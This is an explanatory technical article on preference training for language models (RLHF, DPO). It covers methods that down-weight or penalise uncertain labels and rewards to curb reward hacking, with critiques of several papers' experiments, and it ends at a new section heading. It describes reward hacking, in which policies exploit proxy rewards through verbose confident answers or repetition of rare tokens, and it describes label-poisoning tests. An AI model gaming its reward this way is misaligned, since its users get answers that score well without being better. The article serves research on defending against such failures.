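# Down-weighting uncertain training examples as a defence against reward hacking

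## Preference training, proxy rewards and the pull of each example

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between responses. People, or a model standing in for them, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and an algorithm then makes responses like the better one more probable. Some of these labels are unreliable because annotators make mistakes and reasonable readers disagree, and no set of pairs covers everything the model may write later. A model that follows such data closely can score higher and higher in training while its answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. One proposed defence reduces each example's effect on the model in proportion to how uncertain its label or reward is. The standard algorithms already give different examples different amounts of influence, so judging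 this defence takes a little mathematics.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The classic procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from that model, collect judgements of which response in each pair is better, and use them to fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a single numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that score highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers measure how far the policy drifts from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the starting model. A preference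 pair is a prompt with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

Fitting numbers to comparisons requires a rule that connects the two. Most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that one response beats another depend on the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

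The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The reinforcement learning phase then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \; - \; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

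averaged over prompts. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero only when the two distributions match. Developers can also shift the distribution without changing the model, by sampling $n$ responses and keeping the best. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the resulting divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. Training penalises divergence because a reward model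 is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from.

Reinforcement learning follows the policy gradient by sampling responses and changing the parameters to move each response's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. The advantage is the response's reward minus the average reward for the same prompt, so a positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate this average from a group of sampled responses.

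### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and computing it would take a sum over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives

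$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ leaves a quantity that anyone with the two models can compute, the implicit reward margin:

$$m = \beta\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

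Here $g(y)$ is the policy's gain in log-probability over the reference model, so $m$ is $\beta$ times the gain on the chosen response minus the gain on the rejected one. The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with $m$ as the reward difference, and its gradient follows from the chain rule, since the derivative of $\log \sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(-m)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E} \log \sigma(m)$$

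$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\, \Big( \sigma(-m)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big)$$

Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient. The inner difference sets the step's direction, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the pair's contribution to the step.

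| Margin $m$ | Probability $\sigma(m)$ of the recorded label | Loss | Pull $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair pulls with a coefficient of 0.5. As training continues, if a pair's label fits what the policy has learned elsewhere, its margin drifts towards +2 and its pull weakens. If the label contradicts what the policy has learned, the margin drifts towards −2, where the pair pulls more than seven times as hard as one at +2. Fitting a separate reward model involves the same coefficient, with the reward difference in place of $m$.

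Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, labels the factor $\sigma(-m)$ "how wrong". That description is fair when the label is correct, because a large factor then means that the policy ranks the pair badly and needs a larger correction. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the factor, the language model could degenerate. But by the Bradley–Terry formula, $\sigma(-m)$ is also the probability that a fresh comparison would go against the recorded label, if the implicit rewards were right. DPO therefore pulls hardest on the pairs whose labels are least probable under the policy's implicit rewards. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) builds its case on this. A mislabelled pair tends to have a low margin, because a decent policy favours the response that the label marks as worse, and so the pair receives strong updates. An ambiguous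 pair can also have a low margin once the policy has overfitted. A developer cannot tell from the low margin alone whether the policy or the label needs correcting, so a weighting scheme needs other evidence.

The margin is also a limited measure of progress because it records change relative to the reference model, not which response the policy now favours. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model makes the rejected response $e^{30}$ times likelier than the chosen one. If training narrows that ratio to $e^{10}$, the margin is $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ and the pull drops to 0.12, but the policy would still write the rejected response about 22,000 times as often as the chosen one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, call the region where such policies lie an undesirable solution space, and conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the reference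 model is not too badly wrong. Their warning about fading gradients is sound, but their conclusion seems too strong, because both methods inherit the fault from the reference model. With a true reward difference of 2, the exact RLHF solution in this example also leaves the rejected response $e^{10}$ times likelier.

The other limit is that the loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. As Lambert points out, the chosen response can become less likely during training as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to responses that appear in no pair, so the data contain no direct evidence about them.

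### Proxy reward, gold reward and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score that training increases. In RLHF it is the reward model's output, and in DPO it is the implicit reward $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Reward hacking means that the proxy reward rises while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two examples: long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and repetition of rare tokens that raise the score through a quirk of the reward model. He distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy does improve on the proxy, but the proxy has diverged from the goal.

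Observing the gap directly is expensive, because every point on a curve of true quality needs fresh human judgements. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead used a large reward model in place of human judges. This gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against a proxy alone, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ selection, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The gold reward, which stands in for true quality, first rose and later fell in their runs.

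In that set-up, the gold model always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so no label was wrong by the gold standard. The proxies' mistakes must have had other causes, such as too few pairs, too small a network, or a policy whose responses had moved too far from the proxy's training data. Later experiments added label errors deliberately. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), for example, includes a condition with 25% label noise.

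Ono and colleagues use the same design with current models. They fine-tune a policy, have a gold model label pairs of its responses, train a proxy on those labels, optimise the policy against the proxy, and then evaluate it with the gold model. The gold model is an open reward model with 8 billion parameters for their smaller policies and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. This design makes hacking easy to measure, but it measures only agreement with another model. If the proxy and the gold model share a weakness, such as a bias towards long answers, a policy can exploit it and still appear to improve. Ono and colleagues also chose the settings of every method they compared by its gold win rate. This treats the methods alike, but a developer without a gold model could not do it, so the results are better read as what each method can reach when well tuned.

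### Ambiguity, ignorance and ensembles

Uncertainty about a training example can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the judgement itself. For example, ten people may split five to five over which of two poems is better. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, as when a reward model trained only on recipes and small talk has to score a legal argument. According to *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024), better data or models can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. More votes on the poems, for instance, would only make it clearer that opinion is divided.

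*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) simulates each kind of uncertainty separately in its tests. It creates ambiguity by swapping chosen and rejected responses in part of the training data, and ignorance by presenting material from outside the training distribution. Flipped labels are a rough stand-in for ambiguity because an accidental click on an easy pair is different from an honest vote on a hard one, even though a dataset with a single label per pair records them identically.

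A predicted preference probability near one half does not show which kind is present. It may mean that people would split evenly, or that the reward model has no idea. The usual instrument for telling these apart is a reward model ensemble, several reward models trained on the same task with different random seeds and sometimes on different subsets of the data. If five members all put the probability at 0.5, the pair is probably ambiguous. If they put it at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is the same but the data have not settled the matter. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, uses the standard definitions for $K$ members, the mean as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty:

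$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

To represent ambiguity, *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) has each reward model output a distribution of scores instead of one number. It still treats disagreement between models as a sign of missing knowledge.

Agreement among reward models is weaker evidence of knowledge than disagreement is of ignorance. Houliston and colleagues trained five reward models, each on a random 90% of a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 conversation comparisons. Any two models shared at least 80% of the comparisons, so an error that runs through the shared data would show up in all five without any disagreement. On average, the models picked the human-preferred response in 67% of test pairs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026),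 which combines ensemble disagreement with the spread among several annotations of the same action, explicitly makes the necessary assumption that the size of the reward's error is bounded by a function of the measured uncertainty. Where this assumption fails, a badly overrated response gets no discount.

### Where a doubt can enter training

If a developer can estimate how doubtful an example is, the most direct way to use the estimate is to multiply the example's loss by a confidence weight $w$ between 0 and 1. In DPO the pull becomes $w\,\sigma(-m)$, and in reinforcement learning the weight multiplies the advantage. This is the simplest form of gradient attenuation, and the schemes differ mainly in where they get $w$.

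The developer can also subtract the uncertainty from the reward, training on $r - u$ instead of $r$. Using a deliberately low estimate like this is called pessimism. DPO has no explicit reward to lower, but Houliston and colleagues carry the subtraction through the derivation and find that it shifts the margin. The pull becomes $\sigma(-m - (u_w - u_l))$, where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the uncertainties of the chosen and rejected responses. At $m = 0$, if the chosen response's uncertainty is higher by 1, the pull is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the two responses are equally uncertain, the uncertainties cancel and the pull is the same as it would be without them.

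Uncertainty can also be built into the label. The loss above gives every recorded choice a probability of 1. Label smoothing lowers this to, say, 0.9, which changes the value the margin moves towards as well as how fast it moves.

The developer can instead leave the examples alone and limit how far the policy moves, usually through $\beta$. In DPO, at $\beta = 0.1$, a pair reaches a margin of 2 only after the policy shifts the log-probability ratio of its two responses by 20. At $\beta = 0.5$, a shift of 4 is enough, so the pair's pull on the policy fades sooner. This method requires no estimate of which examples are doubtful, but it limits learning from sound pairs as much as from bad ones.

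## The case for scaling gradients by confidence

Advocates of confidence weighting want a more selective remedy than limiting how far the policy moves overall. They keep every example and its label but give doubtful examples less influence on the parameters. A clear early version comes from computer vision, where the doubtful labels were distance measurements.

### Learned loss attenuation

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, trained networks to estimate how far away each point in a photograph is. Distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another are inherently harder than the rest. Ordinary squared-error training lets the largest errors dominate, whether the network or the measurement is at fault. Kendall and Gal therefore gave the network a second output, a variance $\sigma_i^2$ that it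 predicts from the image for each point $i$. With $d_i$ as the measured depth and $\hat d_i$ as the predicted depth, they minimised the average of

$$\frac{(d_i - \hat d_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma_i^2$$

The first term divides the squared error by twice the predicted variance, so a point with a high predicted variance has less effect on the network. If this were the only term, the network could bring the loss to zero by predicting infinite variance everywhere. The second term prevents this because it rises with the variance.

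Suppose the error at some point is 3. The loss is 4.5 if the predicted variance is 1, about 1.6 if it is 9, and about 2.3 if it is 100. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, 9, and the point's gradient on the depth prediction is then a ninth of what it would be at a variance of 1. The network learns what kinds of input tend to produce large errors, so nobody has to label the noisy measurements. Kendall and Gal called the effect "learned loss attenuation". They stressed that it follows from treating the measurements as true values plus Gaussian noise, and is not an ad hoc correction.

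They extended the method to classification, which is closer to choosing the better of two responses. The network predicts how much random noise to add to its class scores, converts the noisy scores to probabilities, and averages those probabilities over many draws.

The gains were small. On a road-scene dataset, attenuation raised the overlap between predicted and true object regions from 67.1% to 67.4%. On one depth dataset, it cut the relative error from 0.167 to 0.149 but did not change the root-mean-square error. The predicted variance also did not identify unfamiliar images. When Kendall and Gal tested a depth network on indoor scenes from another dataset, its average predicted variance fell slightly, from 0.485 to 0.461, while their separate measure of epistemic uncertainty rose from 2.78 to 4.87. This kind of attenuation handles the types of noise found in the training data.

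Unlike this scheme, the schemes for preference data take the weight from another model, or compute it from the policy and hold it fixed while calculating the gradient. Training therefore cannot lower the loss by reducing a pair's weight, so these schemes don't need the logarithmic term. But without that term, nothing in the loss corrects a badly chosen weight.

### Why DPO looks like a candidate

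DPO gives a pair's gradient more weight when the policy's preference contradicts the label, so flipped labels gain influence as the policy improves. Suppose that 20% of the labels are flipped. At the first step all pairs have equal weight, so the flipped pairs supply 20% of the total. Later, suppose the policy has learned the true preferences well enough that correctly labelled pairs have a margin of +2 and flipped ones a margin of −2. The correct pairs now contribute 0.8 × 0.12 and the flipped ones 0.2 × 0.88, so the flipped pairs supply about 65% of the total weight.

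Houliston and colleagues point out that DPO treats every preference pair equally, although some preferences are much stronger than others, and that its only safeguard against bad pairs is the quality of the reference model. They call for a mechanism that shrinks the updates on pairs known to be weak or wrong, using uncertainty scores, where available, as a proxy for that knowledge. Their own method lowers uncertain rewards, but their argument equally supports scaling each pair's gradient directly.

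They also argue that updates grow when a response is already unlikely, because the gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself. The probability of a rejected response may then keep falling throughout training. The worry is reasonable but overstated, because in a language model's output layer the gradient of a token's probability shrinks along with the probability, which largely cancels the effect of the division. With respect to the token's own score, the gradient of the log-probability is $1 - \pi$, which is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.999 for one with probability 0.001, so the downward push on a rare response stays bounded but does not fade.

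### Geometric averaging of the two responses

A weighting scheme needs some estimate of how doubtful each label is. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses a soft label $p$, the estimated probability that the chosen response really is the better one, which runs from 0.5 for an even pair to 1 for a certain one. If seven of ten annotators prefer a response, $p$ is 0.7. The resulting method, geometric DPO or GDPO, replaces each response's probability by a weighted geometric average of the two:

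$$\pi(y_w) \to \pi(y_w)^{p}\,\pi(y_l)^{1-p}, \qquad \pi(y_l) \to \pi(y_w)^{1-p}\,\pi(y_l)^{p}$$

GDPO makes the same replacement in the policy and in the reference model, and ignores the constants that would make the new quantities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the powers into multipliers. The gain on the chosen side becomes $p\,g(y_w) + (1-p)\,g(y_l)$ and the gain on the rejected side becomes $(1-p)\,g(y_w) + p\,g(y_l)$. Subtracting one from the other leaves $(2p-1)(g(y_w) - g(y_l))$, so the whole construction amounts to multiplying the margin by $2p-1$:

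$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,m\big), \qquad \text{pull} = (2p-1)\,\sigma\big(-(2p-1)\,m\big)$$

The value of $2p-1$ is 0 for an evenly split pair ($p = 0.5$), which has no effect on the policy, and 1 for a pair whose preference is certain ($p = 1$), which has the same effect as in DPO.

| Soft label $p$ | Factor $2p-1$ | Pull at $m=-2$ | Pull at $m=0$ | Pull at $m=2$ |
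|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The attenuation is strongest at negative margins, where DPO's sensitivity to bad labels causes harm. At a margin of 2, a pair with $p = 0.75$ has about as large a gradient as a certain one, because the factor also shrinks the margin inside the sigmoid, so the gradient decays more slowly as the margin grows.

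Since $m$ already contains $\beta$, GDPO is the same as DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each pair, equal to $\beta(2p-1)$. GDPO therefore needs a larger $\beta$, because DPO's usual value leaves the whole gradient too small if most of the factors $2p-1$ are well below 1. In the GDPO paper's search on its main planning dataset, DPO did best at $\beta = 0.1$ and GDPO at 0.3. At 0.3, a pair with $p = 0.95$ has an effective $\beta$ of 0.27, a pair with $p = 0.67$ has one of about 0.1, and a pair with $p = 0.55$ has one of 0.03. Compared with the DPO baseline, GDPO strengthens the early updates from confident pairs as well as weakening those from doubtful ones.

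The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. They had no large collection of repeated human votes, so they simulated soft labels with a bigger model from the same family, PaLM 2-L. They showed it both responses, read off the probabilities it gave to answering "(1)" and "(2)", and averaged over the two orders of presentation. They rounded the same probabilities to get the labels for ordinary DPO. Most labels on the standard public pairs were either near-certain or near-even, so the researchers made new pairs by pairing responses from PaLM 2-L with the datasets' preferred responses. They also built a dataset of about 60,000 training pairs and 861 test goals from Plasma Plan, a collection of everyday goals, such as seeing a movie, each with a human-written list of steps.

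On Plasma Plan, the GDPO policy's plans beat GPT-4's in 72.4% of comparisons. DPO's plans won 66.2%, and those of conservative DPO (cDPO), which uses the same soft labels to smooth the loss, won 35.7%. The starting model's plans won 24.5%. The three methods were much closer on a second measure, the average probability that the judge gave to the policy's plan, which was 55.9% for GDPO, 54.3% for DPO and 45.5% for cDPO. Many of GDPO's additional wins over DPO must therefore have been narrow. The three methods also ranked in the same order when the researchers trained Google's open Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

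GDPO's advantage was smaller in other tests. On the Anthropic helpfulness prompts, its win rate against GPT-4 was 19.8%, compared with 16.2% for DPO, after training on the new pairs, but 18.6% compared with 17.9% after training on the original ones. On summaries of Reddit posts, with the original pairs, DPO did slightly better, at 6.7% compared with 6.4%. This is to be expected from the formula, since graded confidence adds little when nearly every label is at one extreme.

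PaLM 2-L's role in the evaluation is a more serious problem. It labelled the training pairs, wrote one of the two responses in each, helped choose which saved version of each policy to evaluate, and then judged the results. DPO shares this advantage because it also learned from PaLM 2-L's labels, but GDPO received those labels in finer detail and may have learned the judge's preferences more closely. PaLM 2-L agreed with human judgements on 81.3% of a set of plan comparisons, and the gap between GDPO and DPO is about 53 plans out of 861. The researchers also ran each setting only once. GDPO's lead over cDPO is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but its lead over DPO is moderate evidence.

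Another of their experiments tested the effect of mislabelled pairs. They flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the Plasma Plan labels and compared the policies with PaLM 2-L's plans. GDPO stayed ahead of DPO at every level, but it lost slightly more between clean data and 30% flips, falling from 85.5% to 81.1% while DPO fell from 83.2% to 79.6%. This is because flipping a soft label changes $p$ to $1-p$, which reverses the sign of $2p-1$ but keeps its size, so a confident wrong label has as much influence as a confident right one. GDPO therefore reduces the influence of pairs with uncertain labels but offers no protection against confident errors.

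The researchers also argue that GDPO suppresses over-optimisation, because the gap in implicit reward between chosen and rejected responses grew less during training than it did under DPO. This is weak evidence on its own, since gentler updates would slow the gap's growth whether or not they preserved quality. The win rates support their view better.

### A weak model's confidence as the weight

Soft labels from a large model cost money, and repeated human votes cost more. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use a very small model instead. They replace its output layer with one that gives a single score, train it as a reward model on about 30% of the human-labelled pairs, and let it label the rest. If it scores the two responses $s_w$ and $s_l$, the pair's weight in confidence-weighted preference optimisation (CW-PO)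 is

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big)$$

The sigmoid here is the small model's own estimate of $p$, so $C$ equals $2p-1$, the same factor as in GDPO. CW-PO multiplies the whole loss by $C$, whereas GDPO multiplies only the margin by it. In CW-PO, a pair with $p = 0.75$ therefore has half of DPO's pull at every margin. At a margin of 2, for example, the pull is 0.06, compared with 0.12 in DPO and 0.13 in GDPO. The same weight works with other preference losses, and Afzali and colleagues applied it to three.

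The idea grew out of an experiment in which Afzali and colleagues trained larger models on only the pairs that the small model had labelled with the highest confidence. They scored each trained model by the share of prompts on which an independent reward model preferred its response to the starting model's. For the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, an older open model from Meta, the top 30% of pairs gave an average score of 70.0%, compared with 66.7% for all the pairs and 65.7% for human labels. Weighting pairs by confidence avoids having to choose a cut-off and keeps some signal from the less certain pairs. Across six comparisons, weighting averaged 72.3%, against 68.5% for keeping the top 30%.

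In the main experiments, the small models had 125 million or 500 million parameters and the trained policies had 13 or 14 billion. Averaged over three datasets and three losses, CW-PO scored about 3.3 percentage points higher than training on human labels for the same pairs. In the most striking comparison, Afzali and colleagues reached 70.3% with a fifth of the human labels, against 69.7% for DPO with all of them. A difference of 0.6 points in single runs is effectively a tie, but matching DPO at a fifth of the annotation cost would still be useful.

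It is harder to say how much of this improvement is due to the weights, because the comparison with human labels changes both the labels and the weights. Afzali and colleagues also compare CW-PO with an earlier method that uses a weak model's labels without weights, but that method trains its annotator differently. On the conversation data, its annotators agreed with human labels 54.9% of the time on average, against 64.8% for CW-PO's, so better labels may explain part of the improvement. The most informative comparison keeps the annotator and the labels fixed and changes only the weighting formula. The average score was 69.4% when the weight was $p$, which never drops below 0.5, and 72.7% when it was $2p-1$, which gives no weight to an evenly matched pair. This favours strong down-weighting over mild, though the size of the effect is uncertain. For the OPT model trained on human labels from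 the combined conversation dataset, the reported score is 64.4% in one experiment and 71.5% in another, so details of the set-up can evidently change the results by several points.

The benefit also tended to shrink as the policy grew. On the conversation data, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 63.3% with CW-PO and 53.4% with human labels. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 80.6% and 78.8%, and it scored slightly higher, 81.4%, when trained on the weak labels without weighting.

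The scheme depends on the quality of the small model's training data. Afzali and colleagues tested this by corrupting that data so that the model would favour harmful answers. As the corrupted share rose from 5% to 20%, the policy's score on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with weighting and from 70.1% to 62.2% under the earlier method. Weighting reduced the damage but did not prevent it, because a model can be confident in a bias it has learned.

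The second test used fresh responses instead of a fixed dataset. At each step the policy wrote two responses, and the small model labelled and weighted them. A policy with 3 billion parameters trained this way scored 55.1% on the conversation data and 46.2% on summaries, where the judge usually preferred the untrained starting point. A policy that learned from a dedicated reward model scored 85.3% on the conversation data. The unweighted method did about as badly as the weighted one on both tasks. Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's responses no longer resembling those the small model had learned from. Weighting did not limit the harm, which suggests that the small model's confidence scores did not fall along with its accuracy.

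### Weighting tokens to reduce gradient bias

GDPO and CW-PO give one weight to a whole pair, even though a wrong answer about Australia's capital may be wrong only in the name of the city. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives each token its own weight. It also offers the most explicit theory of what a weight should achieve.

They start from gradient bias, the difference between the average gradient on noisy labels and the average gradient that correct labels would give. Let $\eta$ be the probability that a pair's label is flipped, and let $y_w$ be the response that is truly better. For DPO the bias works out as

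$$B = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big(\eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big)$$

This expression does not depend on the margin. Flipping a label removes a pull of $\sigma(-m)$ in the right direction and adds one of $\sigma(m)$ in the wrong direction, and these always sum to 1. This refines the argument from DPO's sensitivity, because a flipped label distorts the gradient by the same coefficient early and late in training, and only the useful pull from the correct labels changes.

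Weighting can reduce this bias, but it also distorts the gradient from correct labels. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound for each effect and minimise a combination of the two, with a constant $\lambda$ to set the balance. The best weight for the tokens at position $t$ is proportional to

$$\exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta\,\|\nabla_\theta \delta_t\|\big)$$

where $\delta_t$ is the contribution of that position to the difference $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$. A position should count for less if its label is likely to be wrong and its gradient is large. As $\lambda$ approaches zero the weights become equal, and as it grows the formula approaches outright deletion of the riskiest positions.

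The theory also predicts that down-weighting hurts when a pair carries more signal than noise. If every label has the same chance $\epsilon$ of being flipped, the average pull towards the better response is $(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \epsilon\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - \epsilon$. With 20% flips, this is +0.3 at the start of training and turns negative only after the margin $m$ passes about 1.4. Zhu and colleagues also find that $\epsilon$ must exceed the average of $\sigma(-m)$ for down-weighting to help, and conclude that it helps with random errors later in training. When labels are noisy because the two responses are close in quality, it helps as long as the annotators' choices are noisier than the policy's implied probabilities.

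Neither the flip probability nor the gradient size is available cheaply, so PORT substitutes a quantity that it can read from the policy's ordinary output. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability the policy gives them and converts the ranks to a scale from 0 to 1. If $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ are the ranks of the $t$-th tokens in the chosen and rejected responses, the weight is

$$w_t = \gamma\, e^{-\rho\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})}$$

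PORT lowers the weight when the policy assigns a much higher probability to the rejected token than to the chosen one, which it treats as a sign of a bad label. This is a rough substitute for the quantity it replaces, with a correlation of 0.45 over 8,752 tokens, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. It also compares tokens that share a position, and the seventh words of two differently built sentences may be unrelated. Most importantly, it relies on the policy's own probabilities, so a correct label that the policy hasn't yet learned can look the same as a wrong one.

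Zhu and colleagues used $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$. Since the ranks can differ by at most 1, every weight lies between about 1.1 and 2.0. All tokens therefore get more weight than in plain DPO, though suspicious ones are amplified less, and the average effect resembles raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to about 0.15. In the tuning runs, changing $\gamma$ made far more difference than changing $\rho$. A run with $\rho = 0$ would separate the two effects by keeping the amplification and dropping the confidence weighting, but the lowest reported setting for $\rho$ is 0.1.

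With that reservation, PORT's results under artificial noise are strong. Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. PORT reached a gold reward of 3.82, against 2.66 for DPO and 3.18 for cDPO. SamS, a method that selects which examples to train on in each batch, came second with 3.68. The spread over three random seeds was 0.23 for PORT and 0.11 for SamS, so PORT's lead is clear over DPO but not over SamS. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, PORT again had the highest gold reward, but SamS had a marginally higher win rate as judged by GPT-4.

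In a safety test, as the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, the proportion of responses that a classifier marked as safe fell from 45% to 38% for DPO, but only from 56% to 53% for PORT. A defence against mislabelling should produce this pattern, and GDPO did not show it in its own flipping test. However, the sample was small, with 100 prompts per method, and a response marked as safe is not necessarily good. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a user asks how to push a sister into a river, and the PORT model replies with a long, irrelevant account of a family's Mother's Day, which the classifier marks as harmless.

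## The case for penalising uncertain rewards

Confidence weighting changes how much an example influences the policy, while pessimism lowers the reward itself where it is uncertain. Under pessimism, the policy therefore gains little by moving towards responses that may only look good. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm must learn from a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions.

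### Lower confidence bounds

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates the problem with a choice among actions that have noisy rewards. Suppose one action has a true average reward of 1 and appears 100 times in the data, while ten others have a true average of 0 and appear once each. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the first action's observed average will be close to 1, but at least one of the other ten will exceed 1 about four times in five. An algorithm that picks the highest observed average will therefore usually pick one of those ten, because its single reward happened to be high.

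Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty $\Gamma(a)$ from each estimate $\hat\mu(a)$, and choose the penalties so that, with high probability, no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. The result is a lower confidence bound, which the true reward probably exceeds. With a penalty of two standard errors, the good action scores about 0.8, and a worthless one scores higher about one time in forty.

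The guarantee takes three steps. Let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest penalised estimate and $a^*$ the action that is truly best:

$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; \mu(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

The first and last steps hold because the penalty is at least as large as the error, and the middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest penalised estimate. The loss is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about the best action, even if the data include few examples of the bad ones. Jin and colleagues prove a similar bound for sequences of decisions, and show that no algorithm can do much better in a class of linear problems.

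When an algorithm can collect new data, it usually adds the uncertainty instead of subtracting it, because trying an uncertain action provides information. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a fixed dataset removes that benefit and leaves only the risk of overestimation. It also notes that pessimism makes the algorithm avoid poorly covered actions even when they are good.

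RLHF resembles this problem because the reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy then chooses among an enormous number of responses, some of which the reward model will overrate by accident. But the guarantee requires the penalty to be at least as large as the reward model's error on every response, and nobody can check this for a neural reward model. The methods below differ in how they estimate the uncertainty and how much of it they subtract from the reward.

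### Penalties from reward model ensembles

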